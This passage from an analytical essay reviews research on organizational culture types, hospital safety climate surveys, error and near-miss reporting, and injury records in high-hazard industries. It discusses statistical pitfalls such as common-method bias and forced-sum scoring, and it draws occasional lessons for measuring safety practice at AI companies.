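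Clan scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.55 with the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire and five of its six scales, and at 0.47 with the shorter survey. Hierarchy scores correlated negatively with both surveys. The questionnaire's remaining scale, awareness of stress, tended to fall as the other five rose and probably doesn't belong in a measure of safety climate.

The HCA researchers also gave a hospital a dominant culture type, but only if its highest culture score beat the other three by at least five points. Under that rule, the University of Texas at Tyler, where market led hierarchy by about three points, would have no dominant type. Of the 40 hospitals, 15 were clan hospitals, 15 were hierarchy hospitals and 10 were "balanced", with no dominant type. Clan hospitals had a significantly better safety climate than hierarchy hospitals. Balanced hospitals scored above hierarchy hospitals on every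 overall measure but below clan hospitals on the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire.

### What a correlation of 0.47 predicts

Squaring 0.47 gives 0.22, so about 22 percent of the variation in answers to the shorter safety survey goes along with variation in clan scores. That is a large share for survey research, and far more than the figure for hierarchy and silence among Korean nurses, which was less than 1 percent. The other 78 percent is not linearly related to clan scores.

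Suppose someone guesses how a particular nurse rated the safety climate. With no information about the nurse, the best guess is the average, and the typical error is one standard deviation. Knowing the nurse's clan score reduces the typical error to the square root of 0.78, or 0.88 standard deviations, a reduction of only 12 percent.

The same correlation looks more useful for comparisons. If both scores follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of respondents, the one with the higher clan score also gave the higher safety rating about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This would help an insurer that covers thousands of hospitals, but it wouldn't help much in deciding whether a particular hospital or AI company takes safety seriously.

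These correlations compare individual respondents, so part of the 0.47 may come from differences in how people at the same hospital see it. The comparison of labeled hospitals shows that hospital averages also differ, but the correlation between those averages could be higher or lower than 0.47. These numbers also don't measure how likely a nurse is to report a hazard.

### Little evidence on market culture

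The American surveys provide almost no evidence on market culture, the type people probably have in mind when they worry about AI companies racing each other. The HCA researchers dropped their market and adhocracy scales because answers within each were too inconsistent. (Lee and Kwon's market scale was also the least reliable of their four.) Singer and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues both measured market culture, but their abstracts give no result for it. Abstracts tend to leave out weak results, so the two studies may have found no clear relationship. That is a guess, and the lack of a clear relationship wouldn't show that market culture has no effect.

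The wording of the market items causes another problem. *Assessing an organizational culture instrument based on the Competing Values Framework* (Helfrich, Li and colleagues, 2007) traces how the items changed as health researchers adapted them. An earlier version, which asked about colleges, described the leader of a market organization as "a producer, a technician, or a hard-driver". A version for hospitals describes managers as "coordinators and coaches" who help employees meet the organization's goals. Among VA staff, that item correlated more strongly with the clan scale (0.77) than with the rest of the market scale (0.63). A hospital can therefore get a high market score partly because its managers are helpful.

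A small study from Taiwan found that hospital staff who saw more market culture rated patient safety management lower. Chiu, Pan and Wei (2008), in *Does Organizational Culture Impact Patient Safety Management?*, collected 181 questionnaires from doctors, nurses and other staff at five medical centers. Clan culture had the strongest relationship with patient safety management, while adhocracy and hierarchy were related to only some aspects of it.

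This is weak evidence against market cultures. Chiu and colleagues wrote their own safety questionnaire, which makes their result hard to compare with the American ones. Five hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of culture from other differences between them. If one of the five was understaffed and also target-driven, it alone could produce much of the correlation.

### A European study with outside auditors

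The largest European study found no significant relationship between culture type and quality management. Wagner and colleagues recruited 188 hospitals in seven countries and measured three outcomes instead of safety climate. At 158 hospitals, quality managers completed a questionnaire on how developed their hospital's quality system was. At 64 of these, trained auditors spent a day checking whether the hospital followed its quality procedures and whether it had implemented clinical safety measures, such as those to prevent infections, falls and medication errors.

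The table shows how much each type differed from clan hospitals, after adjusting for hospital size, ownership, teaching status and management structure. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the types did not really differ.

| Dominant type, compared with clan | Quality system (0–27) | Following procedures (0–16) | Clinical safety measures (0–14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhocracy | +0.50 (*p* = 0.51) | +1.38 (*p* = 0.23) | −0.25 (*p* = 0.81) |
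| Market | +1.15 (*p* = 0.14) | −0.41 (*p* = 0.72) | −1.94 (*p* = 0.07) |
| Hierarchy | +0.44 (*p* = 0.60) | +0.75 (*p* = 0.56) | −1.75 (*p* = 0.15) |

No difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Wagner and colleagues conclude that no single type of culture is best for quality management. This seems fair for the first two columns, since clan hospitals have no consistent lead.

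Market hospitals looked worse in the last column, which comes closest to measuring patient safety. They scored almost two points below clan hospitals, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. With only 64 hospitals, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to four points. The *p*-value is 0.07, and one that low will often turn up by chance among nine comparisons. So the study doesn't show that market hospitals are worse at clinical safety, but it also gives little reason to think they are just as good.

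The measure of culture was also weak because it relied on a few senior managers and considered only dominant culture types. Helfrich and colleagues found that higher-ranking VA employees rated their organization higher on clan, adhocracy and market items and saw it as less hierarchical. Senior managers' views may also be less informative about safety. In *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals*, frontline staff's perceptions of safety climate predicted potential safety events, but senior managers' perceptions did not. A study that asked nurses about culture might have found differences that this one missed.

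### When the same people answer both surveys

The European study had one big advantage over the HCA survey because different people rated culture and quality. That guards against common-method bias, in which a nurse's general feelings about the employer influence both sets of answers.

The size of the problem depends on how much these general feelings influence the answers. Suppose real culture and real safety climate were unrelated, but feelings about the employer accounted for 47 percent of the variation in each set of answers. The two sets would then have a correlation of 0.47. If feelings accounted for only 20 percent, they would contribute 0.20, and something else would have to account for the remaining 0.27.

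Wagner and colleagues' data in effect test this bias, although they don't present it that way. The quality managers who rated their hospital's quality system also rated how highly the hospital valued innovation in care. Each extra point for innovation on a five-point scale went with 1.71 extra points for the quality system (*p* < 0.0001). When auditors did the scoring, the same innovation rating did not predict the scores, with coefficients of −0.04 for following procedures and −0.05 for clinical safety measures.

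The smaller number of audited hospitals can't explain the difference. An effect as large as the first one, relative to the spread of the scores, would have been about 1.1 points on each of the auditors' scales, well outside the margin of error. Some of the difference may be real, because the auditors measured somewhat different things. But a manager who thinks well of the hospital will probably rate it highly in every part of a questionnaire.

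In the American survey by Singer and colleagues, 12,467 of the 18,361 people in the climate sample, or 68 percent, were outside the subsample for the culture survey. A hospital's average climate score therefore came largely from people who had not rated its culture, so one person's bad mood could not have affected both averages very much. The design protects less well against shared moods, because a round of layoffs would make both groups' answers more negative. The groups also overlapped, because the culture subsample came from within the climate sample.

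In the HCA survey, doctors saw more clan culture and less hierarchy than nurses did, and rated safety higher. That difference alone could produce a correlation between clan culture and safety climate. The researchers adjusted for job type, type of intensive care unit, and hospital characteristics such as location and number of admissions, and the results hardly changed. So the correlation doesn't come from doctors being more cheerful than nurses, but the adjustment can't remove differences in cheerfulness among nurses.

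Researchers studying 125 VA hospitals found that patients were more satisfied where staff rated the culture higher on teamwork. Common-method bias can't explain this result, because staff rated the culture and patients rated their own satisfaction. It suggests that clan scores reflect something real about a hospital, though higher satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that patients are safer.

Survey design can also reduce common-method bias. *Value Congruence Regarding Patient Safety Among Nurses and Their Managers*, a recent study of nurses' safety behavior, kept answers anonymous and put the two sets of questions in separate parts of the questionnaire. It still lists common-method bias as a possible limitation, rightly, because a nurse's opinion of the hospital can affect the answers in both parts.

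### Clan questions and climate questions overlap

The clan items overlap with safety climate, as they do with psychological safety, so the two would correlate somewhat even if respondents answered without bias. In the version that Helfrich and colleagues tested, the clan items describe managers as "warm and caring" and the organization as cohesive, with high morale. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire has scales on teamwork, job satisfaction and opinions of management. A hospital where people like their managers and work well together will score highly on both, regardless of what it does to prevent infections.

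The HCA results fit this explanation. The survey's third outcome, measured by four items on how the organization uses data to improve quality, has less in common with warmth and morale. Its correlation with clan culture was 0.33, below the correlations of 0.44 to 0.55. Clan culture accounts for 11 percent of the variation in this outcome (the square of 0.33), half of the 22 percent for the shorter safety survey.

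Overlap may not explain the whole drop, because a four-item scale may also be noisier than a longer one, and noise lowers correlations. Overlap also doesn't make the remaining correlation meaningless, since teamwork and trust in managers could well be part of what makes a hospital safe. But in that case, the finding is closer to a correlation between two measures of teamwork than the phrase "culture predicts safety climate" suggests.

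A study of an AI company should measure outcomes that overlap less with the culture questions. Asking employees whether they think managers care about them is too close to the description of a clan culture. It would be better to check the company's records to see whether it delayed a release the last time a safety test failed.

### Scores that must add up to 100

Hierarchy's bad reputation in these studies depends partly on arithmetic, because respondents usually have to divide 100 points among the four types.

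A nurse might divide 100 points equally among the four culture types, giving each 25. Then a new manager listens to the staff and improves teamwork, so the nurse gives clan 40 points, which leaves 60 for the other three types, or 20 each. The hierarchy score has dropped from 25 to 20 although the hospital hasn't changed any rules. If the nurse also rates the safety climate higher because the new manager takes concerns seriously, the data will show that less hierarchy goes with a better climate.

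This also holds across whole samples. Because the four scores always add up to 100, their covariances with any other measurement must add up to zero. (Covariance is the correlation before adjusting for how widely each score varies.) If the four scores vary equally widely, their correlations with safety climate must also add up to zero. A correlation of 0.47 for clan then means the other three total −0.47. In American hospitals, hierarchy accounts for most of that negative total.

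The findings that clan culture is good for safety climate and that hierarchy is bad for it are therefore not independent. If trust improves the climate and rules make no difference, hierarchy scores will still tend to correlate negatively with climate. Clan scores will likewise tend to correlate positively with it if bureaucracy damages the climate and trust makes no difference. Researchers can't distinguish between these two cases using forced scores alone.

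Clan and hierarchy look like near opposites when culture scores share a fixed total, but not when employees rate each statement separately. In the HCA survey, which used a fixed total, clan and hierarchy scores had a correlation of −0.73. (The fixed total alone would produce correlations of −0.33 among four equally variable scores with no special relationship.) Helfrich and colleagues analyzed a VA survey in which 71,776 employees without supervisory duties rated each statement separately, on a five-point scale of agreement. Hierarchy correlated positively with the other three types, at 0.62 to 0.73. Those figures come from a statistical model of the underlying attitudes. The raw correlations between clan items and the hierarchy scale were lower, at 0.26 to 0.34, but still positive. Many VA employees evidently saw no contradiction between a caring workplace and a rule-bound one.

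The American hospital studies don't necessarily give a company reason to avoid formal safety procedures, even though procedures are a mark of hierarchy. Alingh and colleagues, who also used separate ratings, found that Dutch nurses whose managers enforced safety rules thought their ward took safety more seriously. Wagner and colleagues found that European hospitals with fewer protocols had less developed quality systems, by 1.71 points for each step on a five-point scale. The same quality managers gave both answers, so common-method bias may have affected this figure, but auditors' scores for following procedures were also lower in hospitals with fewer protocols (−0.88, *p* = 0.04).

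Free ratings also have a serious flaw, because a contented employee can agree with every pleasant statement. The VA employees seem to have done something like this. Their clan, adhocracy and market scores correlated at 0.97 in the model, so the questionnaire could hardly distinguish the three types. Helfrich and colleagues suggest that the items measured only two kinds of culture, "humanistic" and "prescriptive".

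This casts some doubt on the other VA result, that both clan and adhocracy cultures are associated with a better safety climate. Hartmann and colleagues used a different questionnaire, but if ordinary VA employees don't distinguish between the two types, both findings may only show that people who like working at their hospital also think it is safe. Making respondents choose between culture types prevents them from rating every type highly, but it can also make types look like opposites when they may not be.

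### Which came first

All of these surveys measured culture and climate at roughly the same time, so none of them can show that culture came first. Suppose a hospital has a fatal medication error. Staff lose confidence in its safety, and management introduces checklists and compulsory sign-offs, which make the hospital feel more bureaucratic. A survey the following year finds a hierarchical culture and a poor safety climate. The bureaucracy appears to have caused the poor climate, when it was a response to the error.

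Improvement programs can shift culture scores in this way. *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study that measured all four culture types before and after such a program and found that staff saw their organization as more hierarchical afterwards. If a program like that also made patients safer, a survey taken at the end would show more hierarchy alongside better safety. Reverse causation can make hierarchy look either better or worse than it is, depending on why a hospital introduced rules and how well they work.

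Some third factor may also drive both ratings. For example, a hospital with too few nurses lacks time for teamwork and careful checks. The HCA researchers adjusted for factors including the number of admissions and the share of patients on public insurance, but not for staffing levels or the quality of local managers. Wagner and colleagues recommend following hospitals over several years, which would help show which rating changes first.

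### Has anyone repeated the surveys?

The American data are now about 20 years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of culture types and safety climate on a similar scale in 2025 or 2026. Sowińska-Domagała and Wolniak (2025) reviewed international research on organizational culture, quality of care and patient safety, but not systematically. Without a fixed procedure for selecting studies, a review can't show how often researchers looked for a relationship and found none.

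The closest new survey is probably *Frequency and Associated Factors of Interruptions During the Medication Administration Process*, an October 2025 study of South Korean nurses. It measured all four culture types with free ratings, but its outcome was how often nurses were interrupted while giving out medicines. Interruptions are closer to a real hazard than opinions about safety are, but the study doesn't test the American finding.

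Outside health care, the May 2026 review *Organizational culture and sport* takes its evidence on the four types from a much older meta-analysis of 84 studies. That meta-analysis covered employee attitudes, efficiency and financial performance, but not safety. It found positive relationships for three of the four types, which is another reason to doubt that an organization must give up one kind of culture to benefit from another.

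Researchers could run a better, inexpensive replication by randomly assigning half of each hospital's staff to rate its culture and the other half to rate its safety climate, so that no one answers both surveys. Some of the culture group could rate each culture type independently, while the rest divide a fixed number of points among the types. This would test whether hierarchy still appears harmful when giving it a higher score doesn't leave fewer points for clan. The same design would work at an AI company with a few hundred employees, but results from one company would only allow comparisons between its teams.

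## Near-miss and error reports

Unlike safety climate surveys, incident logs record what staff did. But the number of reports rises when staff report a larger share of the problems they see, and also when more problems occur.

### The counting problem

Staff also have to notice an event before they can report it, so the full formula has three factors:

reports = events × chance that staff notice × reporting propensity

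A hospital ward can be both safer and more open than another yet file fewer near-miss reports. For example, if staff on two wards notice every near miss, a ward that has 100 in a year and reports 60 percent of them files 60 reports, while a ward that has 40 and reports 90 percent files 36. The second ward files fewer reports because having 0.4 times as many near misses outweighs being 1.5 times as likely to report each one (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6).

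Suppose the first ward gets a new manager and its staff also start reporting 90 percent of near misses. Reports rise from 60 to 90, but the ward is no more dangerous than before. If the manager then reduces near misses to 40, reports fall to 36 even though staff are just as willing to report. Someone who saw only the number of reports would probably misread at least one of these changes.

Staff can easily miss an error even when it is in plain sight. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) begins with a heart surgery patient who was getting lidocaine from a bag that should have contained heparin, which prevents blood clots. An evening nurse discovered the mistake more than 24 hours after the patient had arrived on the unit. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient in the meantime, but they hadn't noticed the error and so couldn't have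 reported it.

*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) says that hospital leaders can't tell from simple counts of near misses whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting more. Dividing the count by the number of patients makes large and small hospitals comparable, but it doesn't show whether a higher rate comes from more danger or from staff being more willing to report.

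Counts for individual employees have the same problem. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, a survey from Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, the odds of giving the workplace's safety culture a better rating were 4.57 times as high for nurses who had reported no events as for nurses who had reported more than 21. The frequent reporters may work in more dangerous places, or they may be more observant and harder to please.

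### Edmondson's eight units

Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors, but found that they had more errors on record. She studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that harmed a patient and errors that could have. The units' recorded error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

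Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists (55 percent) filled in a survey about their unit. Edmondson ranked the units on each measure and correlated the rankings. The error rate correlated at 0.74 with both how well the nurse manager coached staff and the quality of relationships in the unit, and at 0.76 with how well members thought the unit performed.

She argues that staff in well-led units are more willing to report errors, so investigators find out about more of them. The correlations support this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while errors that chart review also found correlated at only 0.31, which was not significant. If well-led units had made many more errors, chart review should have found more errors there too.

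Adverse drug events that involved no mistake, such as an unforeseeable reaction, were unrelated to leadership. The explanation predicts this result, since people have little reason to hide such events. The result also makes it less likely that the well-led units simply had sicker patients or more thorough investigators.

Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. The nurse manager in the most open unit thought it was essential not to punish people for errors. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit, who had hurt a patient, said the manager made them feel "on trial".

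This famous result comes from a study of only eight units, so a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey also directly measured willingness to report, which correlated less strongly with the error rate (0.55, not significant) than coaching did. The charts are not a fully independent check, because the staff who might conceal an error also write them. Edmondson acknowledges that her data cannot separate actual errors from detected ones, and that the idea that open units make fewer errors is speculation.

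In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she attributes the differences to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and to particular doctors and nurse managers. She says, "It's not an 'organizational culture' effect". The study's design supports her, because the eight units came from only two hospitals. A difference between the hospitals could at most divide the units into two sets, not spread them over a tenfold range.

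### A direct test of culture type

Wakefield, Blegen and colleagues (2001), in *Organizational Culture, Continuous Quality Improvement, and Medication Administration Error Reporting*, tested whether culture type predicts reporting. They surveyed hospital nurses about their hospital's culture and quality improvement program. They combined the answers with data they already had on how nurses saw error reporting, including their estimates of what percentage of medication errors got reported.

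Nurses in clan cultures gave higher estimates, as did nurses in hospitals that had gone further with quality improvement, but neither relationship was statistically significant. Barriers to reporting, however, were associated with lower estimates.

An estimated percentage avoids the counting problem in principle, since more errors alone don't raise it. But nurses can only guess at the percentage, because nobody on a ward knows how many errors went unreported. A nurse who rarely notices colleagues' mistakes may assume that nearly all of them are reported. Such noisy guesses make a real relationship harder to detect, so the result doesn't show that clan culture makes no difference.

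Culture did correlate significantly with quality improvement, positively for clan cultures and negatively for hierarchy and market cultures. The nurses rated culture and quality improvement in the same round of data collection, but the error-reporting data came from an earlier round. Common-method bias may therefore have strengthened the correlation with quality improvement more than the correlation with reporting.

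One non-significant result from 2001 is thin evidence for such a basic question. Researchers have since put far more work into narrower predictors.

### Feedback about errors

Much of this work uses the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a questionnaire from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Despite its name, it measures safety climate, not culture type. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* lists its scales. "Communication openness" covers whether staff speak up freely and question those with more authority. "Feedback and communication about error" covers whether staff hear about errors and the changes that follow from reports, and whether they discuss prevention. "Frequency of events reported" covers how often three kinds of mistake are reported: near misses caught before they reach the patient, near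 misses that could have harmed the patient but didn't, and mistakes that could not have caused harm.

One analysis of this survey covered 223,412 staff in 7,816 units of 967 American hospitals, with data from 2008 to 2011. According to Claims Journal's *Hospital Feedback After Staff Report Errors Offer Patient Safety Benefits* (2016), Jonathan Burlison and colleagues at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital compared ten aspects of safety climate. Feedback was the aspect most strongly associated with perceived reporting for all three kinds of mistake. Staff also rated reporting as more likely if they thought the hospital would fix its processes instead of blaming people. James Hoffman, St. Jude's chief patient safety officer, suggests that managers thank staff who file a report and tell them what is being done about it.

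Other surveys also link feedback about errors to reporting. *A cross-sectional analysis investigating organizational factors that influence near-miss error reporting* (Patterson and Pace, 2016) found that hospital pharmacists who considered this feedback insufficient were less likely to report near misses. In *Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh*, each extra point for feedback was associated with 0.43 extra points for perceived reporting, while communication openness was not significantly associated with it. *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)* also found a coefficient of 0.43 for feedback.

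Feedback plausibly encourages reporting because it shows people that reporting isn't futile, and futility was a major reason for silence among nurses. But these surveys probably exaggerate the effect, because the same person rates both feedback and reporting, and the questions overlap. A unit that files no reports cannot tell anyone what changed as a result of them, so reporting can lead to feedback as well as the reverse.

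It helps to ask staff how many reports they themselves have filed. In *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011) surveyed staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals and received 6,807 responses, a response rate of 56 percent. Respondents said whether they had filed no reports, one to five, or more than five in the past 12 months. The middle column of the table shows how the odds of filing more reports changed with each extra point on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the other scales, job, hospital size and accreditation. The right-hand column shows the change in perceived reporting, also on a five-point scale.

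| Aspect of safety climate | Odds ratio for reports filed (95% interval) | Change in perceived reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback about errors | 1.17 (1.03–1.32) | +0.37 |
| Organizational learning | 1.11 (0.94–1.32) | +0.16 |
| No punishment for errors | 1.10 (0.99–1.22) | +0.04 |
| Communication openness | 1.03 (0.92–1.15) | +0.04 |
| Management support for safety | 1.02 (0.90–1.16) | +0.05 |
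| Teamwork within units | 0.97 (0.85–1.12) | 0.00 |
| Good handoffs between shifts and units | 0.79 (0.68–0.91) | +0.03 |

Feedback was the only aspect that significantly predicted more reports. Teamwork and openness, which come closest to a clan culture, made no detectable difference. But the effect of feedback is modest. About 41 percent of respondents had filed at least one report, and one more point of feedback, which is more than a standard deviation, would raise that to about 45 percent at an odds ratio of 1.17. The intervals for feedback and openness also overlap a good deal, so the study doesn't establish that feedback matters more than openness.

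The result for handoffs, in the last row, seems to reflect the counting problem. Staff who thought that information passed smoothly between shifts and units filed fewer reports, with odds 21 percent lower for each extra point. Good handoffs are more likely to prevent errors, leaving less to report, than to make staff secretive. If so, the same problem may affect the other rows. Good teamwork could make staff more willing to report while also preventing the errors they would have reported, leaving an odds ratio close to 1.

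Perceived reporting seems to be a poor guide to actual reports. Staff in quality and safety jobs, who presumably know the incident system best, rated reporting lower than any other group did (3.49, compared with 3.89 among nurses). In *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture at King Abdulaziz Medical City*, most nurses said their unit reported the three kinds of mistake always or most of the time, but 44 percent had filed no report in a year, though some of that 44 percent may have seen nothing to report.

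Denny (2017), in *Medical Error Reporting and Patient Safety*, found the same gap in the American survey data. Communication and feedback, teamwork, lack of fear and support from leaders were all associated with higher perceived reporting of near misses and harmless events, but had little positive relationship with the number of reports people had filed. In a second analysis, of a network of cancer hospitals, Denny added practical factors such as whether staff knew what counted as a reportable event and how easy the system was to use. These contributed modestly to the number of reports. The finding by Burlison and colleagues, though based on nearly a quarter of a million respondents, is therefore about perceptions of reporting.

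### Trust in the manager

In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units of ten American Catholic hospitals, then used the hospitals' own incident logs to count the medication errors each unit reported over the next six months. The average was 12 per unit. Using the logs avoided relying on the same people's ratings for every measure.

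Nurses rated whether their manager was fair and had integrity. They also answered nine questions on "safety organizing", which covers habits such as talking about mistakes and telling the next shift what to look out for. After adjusting for the number of beds, nurses' experience and other differences, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with about 22 percent more reported errors. Each extra point of safety organizing went with about 29 percent fewer. (Units differed less on safety organizing, so a one-standard-deviation increase corresponds to 16 percent more reports for trust and 11 percent fewer for safety organizing.)

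The result for trust fits Edmondson's explanation, since it is hard to see why trusting a manager would cause medication errors. But Vogus and Sutcliffe, contrary to Edmondson, interpret fewer reports as a sign of safer care. They note that units whose nurse managers rated safety highly had fewer reported errors. In another study, *The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), units with more safety organizing also had fewer reported falls. If many reports were a sign of a good unit, these units should have had more reported errors and falls.

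The evidence from nurse managers is weak, because managers see the incident reports and may rate safety lower when many come in. The evidence from falls is better, because a fall is harder to overlook or hide than a late dose of medication, although researchers also learn about falls through staff reports.

Still, both readings can be right. The second ward in the example above is safer and more open than the first, yet it files fewer reports. Safety organizing might reduce errors by more than it increases reporting, while trust mainly increases reporting. Infection Control Today describes research in which nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes to their supervisor reported more of them, which eventually led to fewer errors. On a ward like that, reports would rise and then fall.

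The relationship between trust and reported errors also depended on safety organizing. An extra point of trust was associated with roughly 53 percent more reported errors in units one standard deviation below average on safety organizing, but about 5 percent fewer in units one standard deviation above average. Perhaps trust leads people to report more errors where they seldom discuss mistakes and helps prevent errors where they often do, but report counts alone can't confirm that.

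The incident logs are also very incomplete. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier research in which incident reporting systems captured only 5 to 15 percent of medication errors. At those rates, the average unit's 12 reports would represent 80 to 240 errors. A unit that increased the share of errors it reported from 5 to 15 percent would triple its count without making more errors.

Safety organizing was associated with a larger drop in reported errors in units that treated most patients according to care pathways, which are standard protocols for a given condition. This is another sign that discussion of mistakes, which is typical of clan cultures, can work together with the protocols typical of hierarchy cultures.

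### Culture type, feedback and the local manager

None of these studies measured both culture type and feedback, so none tested whether culture type helps predict reporting once feedback is accounted for. The indirect evidence suggests that it helps little. The one direct test of culture type found no significant relationship with reporting. In Lebanon, teamwork and openness, the most clan-like parts of safety climate, did not predict the number of reports filed.

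Any type of culture can give staff feedback on their reports. A hierarchy can require a written answer to every report within a week, a market culture can set a target for the share of reports answered, and in a clan culture the team lead might mention over lunch what happened. If clan cultures give feedback more often, then clan culture would predict reporting, but only because of the feedback. Knowing a company's culture type would not improve a prediction that already accounted for how the company responds to reports.

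A single label for a whole organization also misses differences between its units. Smits (2009), in *Unintended events in hospitals*, analyzed 1,889 questionnaires from 87 units in 19 Dutch hospitals. Depending on the topic, the unit accounted for 4.3 to 31.7 percent of the variation in answers about safety. The hospital's share was significant on only three of the 11 topics, including feedback, and was at most 6.2 percent. *Additional File 2. Factor Analysis and Reliability Results* reports American data in which even answers about whether hospital management promotes patient safety varied more between units (11 percent) than between hospitals (6 percent).

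*The role of patient safety culture in the causation of unintended events* (Smits, Wagner and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,885 events reported by staff in 28 Dutch units. Emergency, surgical and internal medicine units reported different types of events, and overall safety climate did not explain the differences. Smits and colleagues conclude that their study cannot support the claim that safety culture is a key factor in patient safety.

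The study compared types of events, not reporting rates, so it doesn't rule out an effect of climate on how much people report. Willingness to report was the aspect of climate that best accounted for the differences in event types. Some of the apparent differences between specialties may therefore come from which events staff bother to report, so reporting habits can distort the mix of events in a log as well as the total.

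### Counting events independently

Researchers can get around the counting problem by finding events without relying on staff reports, then checking how many of those events staff reported. Suppose chart reviewers find 50 medication errors on one ward, and staff reported 10 of them. On another ward, reviewers find 20 errors, and staff reported 12. Staff reported 20 percent of the errors found on the first ward and 60 percent on the second. The comparison works even if the reviewers miss many errors, provided the ones they find are about as likely to have been reported as the ones they miss.

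That condition often fails, because charts and reports tend to capture different events. In the Dutch research that Smits describes, doctors examined 7,926 patient records and found 744 cases in which care had unintentionally harmed the patient. Such reviews leave out near misses, which by definition harm nobody. Staff in ten emergency departments reported 522 events, half of which had never reached a patient. Smits therefore recommends using several methods at once.

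Vogus and Sutcliffe suggest direct observation, which can catch near misses that patient charts don't record. An observer follows nurses as they hand out medicines and compares each dose with the prescription. This takes a lot of time, and nurses may be more careful while someone is watching. Smits suggests a less time-consuming method, in which hospitals hold regular reporting periods, such as two weeks every quarter, with follow-up interviews. If a ward files five times as many reports per week in those periods as it normally does, it probably leaves most events unreported the rest of the time.

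Software companies have an advantage here, because computers record much of the work. The engineer who found that a safety test had been run on an outdated model might be the only person who noticed such a mix-up, or one of 30 who did. A script could compare the version number in every test log with the version that the company released, and list all the mismatches. The share of mismatches that were reported would depend on both how often staff noticed them and how often they reported what they noticed. To separate the two, someone would have to ask the engineers who ran the unreported tests whether they had seen the problem.

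Independent counts also let researchers test feedback in an experiment. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the initial testing of a program to improve hospital incident reporting. In a randomized trial of the program, nurses choose which medication events their unit should focus on. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, trained nurses and doctors search patient records for these events and calculate a rate per thousand patient days. If the program works as intended, reports should go up while the rate in the records goes down, so a hospital that counted only reports would mistake the improvement for a rise in errors.

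## Evidence from energy and other high-hazard industries

Nuclear plants, unlike most hospitals, have an outside record to compare with staff surveys, because a regulator inspects them and counts the safety concerns that workers bring to it. Mines, railways and refineries at least count injuries. These industries also run on formal rules, so they offer a good test of whether hierarchy discourages people from reporting problems.

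### Culture type and safety incidents in high-risk work

Colley, Lincolne and Neal (2013), in *An examination of the relationship amongst profiles of perceived organizational values*, surveyed workers in high-risk industries. The workers described what their organization valued, rated its safety climate and said whether they had had safety incidents. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the workers into four groups by how they saw their organization's values. One group saw mainly clan values, another saw mainly hierarchy, and the other two saw one of these combined with market values.

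Workers in the two clan groups rated the safety climate higher and reported fewer safety incidents than workers in the two hierarchy groups.

Workers who saw an emphasis on targets (market culture) reported fewer incidents if their organization also cared about employees' well-being (clan culture), and more if it also stressed formal procedures (hierarchy culture). A company's focus on targets would therefore not have been enough to predict which to expect. Colley and colleagues conclude that the effect of a market emphasis depends on the other values. But both clan groups had good results and both hierarchy groups had bad ones, which is also what we would see if a market emphasis made no difference and only the contrast between clan and hierarchy mattered.

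The survey took place at a single point in time, so injuries may have shaped workers' opinions of their employer. Someone recently hurt on an unguarded machine is unlikely to describe the company as caring. Workers in dangerous jobs may also have more rules and more injuries than office planners at the same company. And since each worker rated the organization and reported their own incidents, common-method bias could have widened the gap between the clan and hierarchy groups. But if workers in clan cultures are more willing to admit to an incident, the true difference is larger than the answers suggest.

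No group saw only market values, so the study has no evidence on a purely target-driven culture. No group saw clan and hierarchy values together either, which Colley and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between employee well-being and managerial control. But many VA hospital employees described their workplace as both caring and rule-bound, so the trade-off isn't universal.

### A dissertation that found no link

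Chenhall's dissertation, *Assessing safety culture, values, practices, and outcomes*, studied one company's plants using accident records instead of workers' memories. It scored the plants on all four culture types and compared the scores with their 2009 rates of recorded injuries, lost work time and severity. Culture type did not predict any of the three.

This seems to contradict the survey by Colley and colleagues, but there were far too few plants to settle the matter. One set of comparisons apparently involved four plants, some of which had met their safety goals for the year. With two plants on each side, a difference would have to exceed four standard deviations to be statistically significant, and researchers normally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. Chenhall found large differences in company values, communication and the use of accident information between plants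 that met their goals and those that didn't, but none was statistically significant. The use of accident information resembles feedback about errors, which was the best predictor of reporting in hospitals.

### Do climate surveys track accidents?

Many more studies have compared accidents with safety climate than with culture type. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarizes three meta-analyses of such studies. A better climate was associated with fewer accidents and injuries, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.39, so climate accounts for 5 to 15 percent of the variation in accidents. Climate correlated more strongly with safe behavior, at 0.43 to 0.61, but workers rated their own behavior in the same surveys, so common-method bias probably explains some of the difference.

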